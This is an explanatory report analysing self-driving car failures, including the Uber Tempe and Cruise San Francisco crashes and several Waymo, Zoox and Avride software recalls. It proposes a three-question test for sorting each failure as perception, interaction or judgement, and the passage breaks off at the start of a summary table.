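One of the eight lost objects was a bus directly ahead of the van. When the bus dropped off the object list, the planner accelerated into the space it still occupied. A passenger would probably have called this reckless driving, and someone writing a report from only the van's movements might have blamed the planner. But accelerating was a reasonable plan given the data the planner had received, which described an empty lane.

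Even a high success rate at traffic lights can be too low. The van passed 312 of 316 lights (98.7%) without a takeover. In three of the other four cases, it classified a red light as green or off, and in the fourth it failed to detect a green light. The four failures occurred over 26 rides, or one every six or seven rides.

These percentages are rough because, with only 30 events, perception's true share could be anywhere from about 25% to 58% from chance alone. Seegert and colleagues also sorted causes by software module, which left no category for interaction. The six cases of getting stuck arose because the planner couldn't distinguish a parked vehicle from one waiting in a queue. A human driver would look at the brake lights, the hazard lights and whether anyone was unloading, which partly means working out what other people intend.

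The van may also be a poor guide to commercial robotaxis. It was a prototype whose object detector relied on lidar alone, and the team had switched off the occlusion-handling modules because they were inadequate. It needed human help far more often than established operators' cars do. Those operators have had years to fix the most common faults, and the remaining ones may have a different mix of causes. Seegert and colleagues say their proportions roughly match those in other field tests, but most of those tests rely on companies' own disengagement reports.

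### Uber in Tempe, 2018

The best-documented case of a perception system changing its classification of an object is the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. An automated Volvo SUV that Uber was testing with one operator on board hit her as she pushed a bicycle across a 45 mph road at night, away from any crossing.

The car did detect her, according to the NTSB, 5.6 seconds before impact, when it was travelling at 44 mph and was roughly 110 metres away. Braking firmly, it could have stopped in well under half that distance. The software classified her first as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist. It tracked her until the crash but never correctly predicted her path.

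The labels mattered because the software used them to forecast movement. It expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along the lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that the software treated her as a new object whenever the label changed. It then stopped using her earlier positions, which would have shown her moving steadily across the road.

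Several of the other causes were design decisions. Fortune (2019) quotes the investigators' finding that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software assigned no expected destination to pedestrians outside a crossing. It might still have predicted Herzberg's path from her speed if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian. Because Uber was worried about false alarms, the software held off braking for one second after detecting an emergency, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. If hard braking could no longer prevent a collision, the car only slowed gradually and sounded an alert.

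The software determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent, which was too late to avoid it within the software's braking limits. The design then relied on the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone and had been looking down for most of the previous five seconds. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

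Uber's perception system detected Herzberg but misclassified her. This was a perception failure, since a correct and stable classification might have saved her. But a system that kept her tracking history when her classification changed, or one that braked sooner, might also have saved her. Uber later changed its software to keep the tracking history of reclassified objects and to brake hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe.

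### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan struck a woman crossing a San Francisco street against the signal and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, ran over her and stopped, then started again and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise (2024) released a technical review by Exponent, an engineering consultancy, and Koopman combined the review's data into a single timeline.

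Perception worked for the first 35 seconds. The robotaxi detected the woman on the pavement, classified her correctly and tracked her until the Nissan hit her. It sped up while she was crossing its lane because it correctly predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived, but Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The robotaxi then predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. It took no precaution because its planning considered only whether either of them would enter its own path, a limitation that better sensors would not have fixed.

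Perception failed after the first impact. Within a second, the robotaxi was only intermittently classifying and tracking the woman. She landed in its lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Exponent calculates that a brake command at that moment would have avoided contact. The robotaxi sent one about half a second later, after detecting an unidentified obstruction, and struck her at 18.6 mph. Exponent thinks a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her as well. Koopman replies that the industry advertises superhuman reaction times and that this car did not react particularly quickly for a computer.

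The dragging began with an error about where she was. Just before impact, the lidar sensors that the collision system relied on had only her raised leg in view, and the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. It therefore recorded a side impact, for which it was programmed to pull over to the outermost lane. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but because of a map error the software failed to identify this as a stopping place, and the car moved off less than a tenth of a second after stopping. One of its cameras had her legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them.

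Exponent adds that the intermittent classification did not contribute to the dragging, because the collision system treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a person. Cruise's software misjudged the woman's location, whereas Uber's had misclassified Herzberg.

Correctly locating her would have prevented the dragging, so this part of the crash was a perception failure. Moving off at once was also a bad decision. Exponent says an alert human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) says the car would not have dragged her if it had been required to wait for confirmation from remote staff. They connected only when it was already moving.

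### A pole, and sixteen gates and chains

Waymo's recalls offer more recent evidence, and they concern objects rather than people. On 21 May 2024 an empty Waymo pulling over in a Phoenix alley drove into a wooden utility pole at low speed. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covered 672 vehicles, such a crash required a pole within the road boundaries and in the car's intended path, no hard road edge on the map between the pole and the driving surface, and nothing else nearby that the car would avoid. The perception system also had to give the pole a "low damage score".

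The filing doesn't define that score, but its name suggests that it estimates how much harm hitting the object would do. If so, the car had detected the pole but misjudged what kind of object it was. A correct account of the car's surroundings would have included a solid wooden post, so this still fits the definition of a perception failure, with the map as a contributing cause. In *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024), a blog post, Koopman suspects that the car could have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble, and that the fault appeared only when it pulled over. He asks how such a score for a utility pole got through reviews, simulation and road testing.

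The second recall is harder to classify as a perception or planning failure. In May 2024 NHTSA began investigating Waymo over collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles, among other incidents. The agency cited seven collisions with gates or chains since December 2022, and Waymo later reported nine more. None caused an injury. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), covering 1,212 vehicles, attributes the crashes either to how the cars detected the barriers or to how they responded after detecting them. The first kind is a perception failure, such as missing a chain that falls between lidar beams, and the second is a planning error, such as trying to drive through a gate after detecting that it is closing. An outsider can't tell how many of the sixteen collisions were of each kind.

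Waymo had finished installing the software fix in December 2024, more than four months before it filed the recall. NHTSA closed its investigation in July 2025, citing both recalls, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025). The agency had earlier said that several of the collisions involved "clearly visible objects".

### Do mature fleets still miss people?

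Defenders of the current technology argue that these cases are old, minor or about unusual objects, and that cars with lidar, radar and cameras now seldom fail to detect a person. The sensors can compensate for one another's weaknesses, since lidar works in the dark, radar works better in rain and fog, and cameras detect colours and signs. In Tech Brew (2026), Edwin Olson, who runs the driverless car company May Mobility, accepts that every system has trouble with some unusual sights, but says general-purpose vision algorithms "do a pretty good job" with them and that situations involving human behaviour are trickier.

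The older crashes partly support him. Uber's car detected Herzberg more than five seconds before hitting her, and Cruise's car tracked the woman for over half a minute before the Nissan hit her. In both crashes, the problem was what the software did with the detection, and companies have had years to improve that. Neither of Waymo's two recalls involved a car hitting a person.

Recognition still fails in mature fleets. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in April 2026 in which its cars "did not recognize" ramp closure signs and drove past them into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. The cameras may well have captured the signs clearly, in which case the software failed to interpret them. The cause of a false alarm can be just as unclear. NHTSA closed an investigation of Zoox after the company recalled software that may have "incorrectly anticipated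 a collision" and braked too hard. The software could have detected an object that wasn't there or badly predicted the path of a real one.

Outsiders also can't check how often the cars fail to detect people. If an undetected pedestrian steps back in time, there is no crash to report, and California's new hard-braking reports don't cover commercial service. Even a very low failure rate could matter in a large fleet. If the cars passed ten million pedestrians a month and failed to detect one in a million, they would miss ten people a month. Olson's argument is also weaker for Tesla's robotaxis, which have no lidar to detect what the cameras miss.

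## The case that rare situations are the hard part

A robotaxi can detect everything around it, have nobody to negotiate with, and still do the wrong thing. For example, it may detect a row of cones and steer between two of them. Some people think such judgement failures are the main obstacle, because odd situations, which engineers call edge cases, keep arising on the road and no company can prepare its software for every one.

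Journalists covering Waymo's recalls have made this argument most directly. TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* argues that the company's expansion is "exposing edge cases faster than the software can handle them". Knutsson writes in *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk* that roadworks are hard for the cars when "lanes, cones and signs change quickly". Koopman's point about the special rules for school buses also supports this argument. Waymo partly agrees, having attributed its latest freeway recall to unusual circumstances, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

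If this view is right, better sensors won't help much, because the car has already detected the cones, and better forecasts of pedestrians won't help where there are none. The car needs something closer to general knowledge, such as that floodwater can hide a deep dip, or that people may be working in a lane behind cones. Human drivers depend on this kind of knowledge because they get so little practice with rare situations. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would need more than 800 years to cover 10 million miles. Most people therefore never encounter a given once-in-10-million-mile situation, and those who do must handle it without having seen it before. They often manage, though people also drive into floodwater.

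### How rare events add up

A robotaxi fleet that drives 4 million miles a week covers 208 million a year. If a situation arises once in 10 million miles on average, the fleet will encounter it about 21 times a year. A test programme of 9 million miles a year, roughly what all companies together reported for California in 2025, will encounter it about once a year on average, and has about a 41% chance of not encountering it at all in a given year.

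| The situation arises once in | Encounters a year in testing (9 million miles) | Encounters a year in service (208 million miles) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million miles | 9 | 208 |
| 10 million miles | 0.9 | 21 |
| 100 million miles | 0.09 | 2 |
| 1 billion miles | 0.009 | 0.2 |

The rarest situations matter mainly if there are many kinds of them. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds, each arising once in 100 million miles. The fleet would then meet one of them every 100,000 miles, or about 40 times a week. The company would encounter about 86 of the 1,000 kinds in a year of testing and about 875 in a year of full service, about 800 of them for the first time.

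Growth can therefore produce more failures even while the software improves. Waymo's recall over gates and chains in May 2025 covered 1,212 vehicles, and its closed-lane recall in November 2026 covered 4,488, or 3.7 times as many. Recall counts are only a rough guide to mileage, but if mileage grew by the same factor while the failure rate per mile halved, the number of failures would still rise by 85%. The rate would have to fall by 73% to keep the number level. Residents and regulators notice the number of failures, while a passenger's risk depends on the rate, so the cars can cause more problems for residents and regulators even as they become safer for passengers.

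A fleet also meets new situations when it starts using new kinds of road. Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, after years of carrying passengers on city streets. A closed lane on a freeway differs from one on a city street because the traffic is faster and the car has less time and fewer places to stop.

However, the arithmetic assumes that a company learns about a situation only by encountering it on the road. Engineers can also simulate situations or stage them on a closed track if they think of them first, and flooded roads and coned-off lanes are easy to think of. Rarity therefore explains failures in unforeseen situations better than failures in predictable ones. Waymo's recalls in 2026 mostly concern predictable situations.

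### Floodwater on a 40 mph road

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected water that the car might not be able to cross, and the car "proceeded at reduced speed", according to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The filing describes only one event. *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*, an article on the car news site Motor1, places the problem in Texas and describes more than one car getting stuck.

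According to Waymo, the 3,791 recalled vehicles tended to slow but not stop on higher-speed roads after detecting a lane that might be too flooded to cross. Slowing down is a reasonable response to a puddle, but a car that only slows down still ends up in deep water, where a human or automated driver can lose control.

Waymo left the filing's section on the cause blank, so outsiders can only guess why the software slowed the car instead of stopping it. One possibility is that stopping on a fast road risks a rear-end crash, since a driver behind may not expect it. That would explain why the filing describes the defect as limited to higher-speed roads. A planner that weighs a possible rear-end crash against a possible deep flood could slow the car as a compromise, even though slowing does little to avoid the flood.

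This is the best example of a judgement failure in the recalls. The car had detected the water but not its depth, and an unknown depth is a good reason to stop, so it had enough information to make the right choice. A defender of the perception view could still object that an accurate depth might have led the car to stop. Depth is hard to measure from a distance, because the sensors mostly register the surface. But a human driver can't measure it either, and doesn't need to in order to decide to stop.

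On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars out of more of the places and weather conditions in which they might meet a flooded, higher-speed road. It called these restrictions "additional", which suggests that it already had some and had anticipated the hazard. Four days later, its safety board decided on a recall. When Waymo filed the recall on 6 May, it was still developing a permanent fix, and NHTSA told it to submit an amended report describing one.

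The interim measure reduces how often the cars encounter floodwater without changing how they respond to it. This may be sensible for now, but it depends on accurate forecasts and maps of where water will collect. If they miss a flood, the car may again slow down and drive into the water.

### Thirteen cars in construction zones

The freeway work-zone recall began with the six cars that missed ramp closure signs at planned construction zones in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had taken measures to improve how the cars noticed and responded to closures. On 18 May, despite those measures, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into freeway lanes with active construction.

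Another passenger, Elliot Slade, described a similar experience that month. He was riding along Highway 101 when his car reached a construction zone. The car "went through the cones and then sped up straight away", he said in ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), and police followed it. Speeding up made the mistake worse. A human driver who had strayed into a closed lane would normally slow down and look for a way out, since there might be workers ahead.

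Waymo said the seven Bay Area entries may have happened because the software was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", because it failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The company did not name the other hazards, and it again left the section on the cause blank.

A simplified example shows how the first reason could work. Many planners add up penalties for the risks on each possible path, then choose the path with the lowest total. Suppose staying close behind a braking vehicle carries a penalty of 8, and crossing a line of cones carries a penalty of 5. The car crosses the cones, even if it has detected all of them. Engineers could keep it out of the closed lane by raising the penalty for crossing cones to 20. But if a lorry were sliding towards the car and the closed lane were empty, crossing the cones might be right, and the higher penalty could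 prevent it. The correct ranking of hazards depends on the situation, so proponents of this view doubt that engineers can write it down in advance.

The 13 entries happened on only three days, but the arithmetic treats encounters as independent. Cars in a fleet run much the same software, so if one car fails at a road layout, the next is likely to fail there too. The 13 entries may therefore represent only a handful of distinct situations. Human drivers vary more, so when one makes a mistake at a confusing closure, the next is less likely to repeat it. A fleet is easier to correct afterwards, though, because a single software update can fix every car.

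Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on 8 June to recall the 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a human driver. In the first version of its recall filing, dated 17 June, Waymo promised software improvements in general terms. The amended version of 2 July describes changes to address both suspected faults. The new software recognises construction zones better and gives them more priority over other hazards. It also slows the car if it may already be inside one, and improves its response to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also changed how it identifies planned closures and made it easier for remote assistants to help. Freeway rides resumed from 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless car had the update.

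### California's freeway ban

Waymo's cars were entering closed lanes again by the autumn. The company counted eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

The next day, on Interstate 280, a Waymo tried to get past a line of highway patrol cars. Officers were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow and hold back traffic so that crews can clear debris from the road. According to Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, the Waymo came up to the stopped traffic, edged towards an opening near the patrol cars, hesitated and briefly used the shoulder. The officers closed the gap, and the car eventually returned to the queue. Potter reports in *Waymo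 Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that one officer had swerved in front of the car to make it slow down.

The traffic break only partly supports the view that rare situations are the hard part. The car edged and hesitated around the patrol cars without hitting them, so it had probably detected them as vehicles. It treated a deliberate barrier as an obstruction it could drive around, which looks like a failure to work out what the situation called for. But the officers had placed their cars to tell everyone behind them to stay back, and every human driver in the queue understood. If the Waymo detected the patrol cars correctly but misread what the officers meant, this was an interaction failure. Traffic breaks are also routine for the highway patrol, even if any one driver seldom meets them.

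*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated its software on the day of the traffic break to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three more cars entered lanes that crews had closed with cones. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department said the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, despite the company's earlier restrictions and corrections.

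The ban became public on 17 November. By then Waymo had also paused freeway rides in its other freeway markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, but it continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. On 19 November it filed the closed-lane recall and a separate one over officers' hand signals. For the closed lanes, the interim remedy was again to keep the cars off freeways, and the company had no final fix by the end of the month. Waymo said the closed-lane incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, and called them "largely isolated incidents".

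To return to California freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). The department asked for evidence of both perception and judgement, and did not identify either as the source of the trouble.

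### Detecting a cone and recognising a closure

The weak point of the rare-situations view is that failing to recognise a construction zone sounds like a perception failure, and several accounts of the June recall treat it as one. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* attributes the incidents to software that "repeatedly failed to recognize ramp closures and construction zones". The AI Incident Database (2026), a public catalogue of harm and near-misses involving AI, records that all 13 cars entered after failing to recognise closure controls. Neither mentions the possibility that the cars recognised the zones but gave something else priority.

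Whether an error counts as a perception failure depends partly on what "perception" means. A car that drives between cones without hitting them has probably detected them, but it may not have worked out that a line of cones marks a closed lane. If perception means listing objects, the car perceived the scene correctly but misinterpreted it. If perception includes interpreting signals, the car failed to perceive one, because a line of cones is a signal just as a closure sign is.

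The broader meaning of perception is closer to how engineers use the term, since they include working out where the car can drive. It also leaves fewer failures to support the rare-situations view. The six Phoenix entries are perception failures under either meaning, because the cars failed to recognise signs. Perception accounts for the whole recall if all seven Bay Area entries were also recognition failures. If the software instead recognised the zone in all seven but ranked other hazards above it, judgement accounts for seven of the 13 entries, just over half.

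Waymo could replay the recorded scenes with the lane correctly labelled as closed, which would probably show whether the main problem was recognizing the closure or responding to it. If the simulated car still drove in, recognition was not the main problem. The company has not published such a test. The November recall doesn't settle the question either, since Wilkins quotes the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which covers both.

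The return of the problem after the June update is equally ambiguous. A fix based on one set of closures may not have worked on the next layout, which would support the view that rare situations are the hard part, or the cars may still have had trouble recognising cones and signs, which would point to perception. The update was meant to improve both recognition and priorities, so its failure to stop the entries doesn't favour either explanation.

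Construction zones may not be rare. TNW's article complains about edge cases, but it also calls construction zones "a daily feature of American freeways". A proponent could reply that closures are common but each has its own arrangement of cones, signs, lights and workers, and only some arrangements cause trouble. That is plausible, but it makes the view hard to test, because almost any failure looks rare when described in enough detail, for example as "a closed lane with a gap in the cones beside a braking lorry at night" rather than "a closed lane".

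A fairer measure would be the share of closures that the cars handle correctly. If Waymo's cars met 100,000 closed freeway lanes in the autumn and entered 11, they failed about once in 9,000 encounters, and the failures probably involved something unusual about those closures. If they met only 1,000, they failed about once in 90, which would suggest trouble with ordinary roadworks. Waymo publishes how many miles its cars drive without a human, but not how many closures they meet.

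## How to sort a failure, tested on the recalls

Someone who counts a line of cones as a signal will blame perception for the freeway closures, while someone who counts it as a row of objects will blame judgement. Both can accept every fact in Waymo's filings. Any count of failures therefore needs a sorting rule first. Three questions, asked in order, supply one:

1. Would a perfect list of the objects and signals around the car have prevented the failure? If so, it is a perception failure.
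2. If not, would knowing what the people present intended have prevented it? If so, it is an interaction failure.
3. If neither would have helped, was there a better action the car could have taken? If so, it is a judgement failure.

For the woman who steps off the kerb, the test classifies the failure as perception if the software never detected her, interaction if it wrongly predicted that she would wait, and judgement if the car swerved into a cyclist when it could have stopped. Some crashes involve none of these failures, such as when a distracted driver hits a robotaxi from behind at a red light.

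### Where the test breaks

The test depends on what belongs on a perfect list. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo, defines a "traffic control device" as any sign, signal, marking or other device whose main purpose is to instruct, warn or guide road users. The definition covers the signs and lights on school buses and "channelization devices", which include cones. If "signals" means these devices, cones and stop signs belong on the list, but a police officer's raised hand does not, because a hand isn't a device.

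This boundary is only a convention, but it makes sense because the meaning of a gesture depends much more on the moment than the meaning of a sign does. Koopman points out that a stop sign means one thing on a post and another on a school bus or in a crossing guard's hand. Engineers can look up each of those meanings in advance. But when an officer waves, the car has to determine whether the wave is meant for it or for the van in the next lane.

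Even with that convention, a hand signal is both an object to detect and an act of communication. A car might drive past an officer's raised arm because its cameras missed the arm, which is a perception failure, or because its software detected the arm but treated the signal as meant for someone else, which is an interaction failure. A bystander would see the same thing in either case.

Another weakness of the test is that it assigns each failure to one cause, even when any of several fixes might have been enough. Elaine Herzberg might have survived the Uber crash if the software had classified her correctly, kept her earlier positions or braked sooner. The test favours perception because it asks about perception first and stops at the first yes. Suppose there are ten failures, and either better detection or a better forecast of what people would do would have prevented the harm in each.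 The test would count all ten as perception failures, but it would count them all as interaction failures if the question about intentions came first. A fair count has to show the other defensible answers too.

The answer to the question about intentions should also be yes if the people would have been fine had they known what the car was going to do. The family at the kerb in Brown's video jumped back because they could not tell that the car was about to move, and a car that understood their intentions perfectly could still have startled them.

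The question of whether a better action was available has the opposite problem. The answer is almost always yes, because the car could have avoided the failure by not driving at all. It makes more sense to ask whether a competent driver with the same information would have done better. For the flood recall, the answer to this stricter question is still yes, since a driver who could not judge the depth of the water should have stopped.

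### Why Waymos passed stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children. The bus driver switches on flashing red lights and extends a stop arm, a stop sign that swings out from the side of the bus. In Texas, for example, other drivers must stay stopped while those signals are active.

NHTSA began investigating Waymo in October 2025, after a media report about one of its cars in Atlanta. The car had no safety operator on board. According to NHTSA, it stopped at first, then drove around the front of a stopped school bus, near students who were getting off, and past the extended stop arm on the other side.

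In December Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. According to its account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo had already designed the cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles such as public buses and school buses, but a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. It then moved off to clear the path while the school bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

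The first event Waymo traced to this behaviour happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then carried on. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, and the company updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations related to the behaviour and no collisions.

The cars had already stopped or were stopping for the bus, so a better list of signals would not have kept them there. They would have stayed if the software had correctly predicted that the bus driver meant to stay put, since they could not then have been blocking the driver. By the test, this was an interaction failure, because the software had detected the bus but misread what its driver wanted.

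Waymo's remedy suggests a judgement failure instead. The new software no longer prioritises getting out of the way over staying still for a bus with active signals. This change would work even if the software still misread bus drivers. A human driver who wrongly thought that a bus wanted to pull out should still wait, because the law requires it. The case for judgement is therefore nearly as strong as the case for interaction, and the failure counts as interaction mainly because the test's question about intentions comes before its question about actions.

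### "Is this a school bus with active signals?"

The violations continued after the update. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on one of them. Just before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. It was a clear, dry morning, and the bus had its red lights on and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

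Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before the assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and five of them had human drivers.

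With a correct account of the bus's signals, the Waymo would have stayed where it was, so this counts as a perception failure under the test. The label is awkward because the software had stopped correctly and a person gave the wrong answer. The test has no class for mistakes by remote staff, and "perception" fits only if the staff count as part of the system. The failure could also be classed as one of judgement. The car's question shows that the software had some evidence of a school bus, and a careful driver with that evidence would probably have looked for children before accepting a one-word answer from remote staff in Michigan.

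In the Atlanta incident, the bus was partly blocking a driveway that the car was leaving, and the car's sensors had no view of the bus's lights or stop sign, a Waymo spokesperson told Car and Driver, according to GearCrushers. If hidden signals belong on a perfect list, this was a perception failure. If the list covers only what the sensors could have detected from the driveway, it was a judgement failure. That list would still include the bus, students getting off and the crossing control arm (the bar that swings out from a bus's front bumper), and a competent driver would have recognised a school bus stop from those alone.

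One kind of traffic violation therefore had at least three possible causes. Programming the cars to stop making way for school buses would not correct a remote assistant's mistake or help a car detect lights on the far side of a bus. This may partly explain why the violations continued.

### A recall that did not end the problem

By the time of the recall, Austin's school district had listed 19 violations, at least five of them after the update, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. On 14 January, two days after the violation on East Oltorf Street, the district reported another, involving a bus on a special-needs route. Koopman counts two failed fixes. He says Waymo refused the district's request to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running.

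On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the agency's finding that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished the update. The agency will examine whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It has not published the total number of incidents. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

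The fix may have helped even if most of the violations came after it. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the update, and almost a year passed between the update and the query. Suppose the cars passed 20 buses illegally in those two months and 25 in the year afterwards. Most of the violations would have followed the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen by nearly 80%. If all 25 happened by the end of March, the rate up to then would have fallen by less than half. Both patterns fit what NHTSA has said.

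The number of known cases in a city also depends on how they are reported. So many are from Austin because its buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing illegally, while in Atlanta the reports depend on someone noticing. Koopman roughly calculates that Waymo's record at school buses may be ten times worse than that of human drivers. Five people also drove past the bus on East Oltorf Street, but one morning on one street is too little evidence to estimate how often human drivers break this rule.

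In a December 2025 letter, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car has encountered a stopped school bus, which would give a failure rate. It also asked for video of each incident alongside the car's planned path and the paths it predicted for other road users, with extra views of what the car perceived if those don't explain its behaviour. An investigator could use this material to answer the questions about lists and intentions directly.

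### The officer who disappeared from view

On 19 November 2026 Waymo filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole driverless fleet, because cars "failed to stay stopped" for police hand signals, according to Rivers. Claims Journal reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November.

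Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, treats the hand signals and the highway patrol's traffic break on Interstate 280 as symptoms of the same problem. He argues that driving is a social activity as well as a set of rules, and that "this was always going to be the hard part for robotaxis." His first traffic break in California confused him because he had never heard of one, but he slowed down and stayed back because he could tell from the police car swerving across the lanes with its lights on that he shouldn't pass.

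The collision supports him less clearly than the traffic break does. The Waymo had followed the officer's directions correctly, so it could detect the officer and interpret a gesture. The trouble started when it lost its view. Suppose an officer holds up a palm, the car stops, and a lorry then passes between them while the traffic light is green. A human driver would keep waiting, because the officer is obviously still there and still wants the traffic to stop. A car could move off for any of these reasons:

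- The software drops the officer from its list of objects, much as the Munich van's software dropped the bus ahead of it. A perfect list that kept track of hidden people would have prevented this, so it is a perception failure.
- The software keeps the officer on its list but treats the instruction as lasting only as long as the arm is in view. The officer meant it to last until the next signal, so this is an interaction failure.
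- The software keeps both the officer and the instruction but gives the green light priority. That is a judgement failure.

Waymo's description of an obstructed officer fits all of these. Interaction seems the best provisional label, because the recall is about cars that did not stay stopped after an instruction, and part of what an instruction conveys is how long it applies. But someone who put hand signals on the list with traffic lights, instead of treating them as communication, would call the same event a perception failure.

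### The recalls from 2022 to 2026

Four companies (Cruise, Pony.ai, Waymo and Zoox) recalled automated driving systems between 2022 and 2025, according to a chart in NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026). Avride followed in 2026. Many of these recalls concern other vehicles rather than pedestrians or police, so sorting them requires care about what counts as reading people.

Cruise's first recall is fairly easy to sort. VehicleSafetyRecalls' *Software may cause improper ads response* describes software that, when turning left across traffic, could wrongly predict another vehicle's path or react too little to a sudden change in it. Knowing where the other driver was going would have prevented either mistake, so this is an interaction failure.

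The next recall looks similar but goes under judgement, because the error is about how a hinged vehicle moves, not about a person. Cruise's software could mispredict the movement of articulated buses and tractor-trailers, according to VehicleSafetyRecalls' *Ads software error may cause crash*. When a long vehicle turns, its back does not follow the same path as its front. The software could correctly predict where a bus driver wanted to go and still be wrong about where the rear section would swing.

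VehicleSafetyRecalls' *Software may cause unexpected braking* describes Cruise's 2024 recall of software that could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind. The software may have misjudged what the cyclist intended to do and predicted a collision, which would make this an interaction failure. Or it may have estimated that the cyclist was closer than they were, or responded badly to a correct prediction, since braking makes a rear-end crash more likely.

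Zoox's four recalls in 2025 are just as varied. The March recall was for unexpected hard braking. In April the company recalled software that could predict inaccurately when another vehicle "slowly approaches perpendicularly and stops", according to CarComplaintData's *Recall 25E029000*. This is close to the creeping at junctions that Brown describes, so it counts as an interaction failure.

The May recall is a clear perception failure. If a person was lying right beside a Zoox that was stopped or barely moving, the car could drive away "without continuing to detect" them, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025). Zoox argued that the risk did not exist at higher speeds, partly because the cars were very unlikely to lose track of someone while moving. If a collision had put the person there, a separate system would detect the impact and alert remote staff.

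In December Zoox recalled 332 vehicles that had crossed lane lines unnecessarily at or near junctions, sometimes stopping in front of oncoming traffic. It had found 62 instances in a little over three months. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) lists several root causes, which fall into more than one class. Some cars had mislabelled double-parked vehicles, which is a perception failure. Others had changed route unexpectedly or made "poorly executed attempts" to avoid blocking cross traffic, which are closer to judgement failures.

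The last two recalls are from 2026. Zoox's software might not detect heavy smoke, particularly at emergency scenes, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). Avride's software could make its cars change lanes, merge or veer without yielding or keeping a safe distance, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Vehicle Movement* (2026). Avride's failure fits most naturally under interaction, because yielding is a negotiation with another driver, but the cars may also have failed to detect the vehicles beside them, which would be a perception failure.

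The table gives each recall its most plausible class, with other defensible classes in the last column.

| Filed | Company | Defect | Class | Could also be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Cruise | Mispredicted another vehicle's path when turning left across traffic | Interaction | – |
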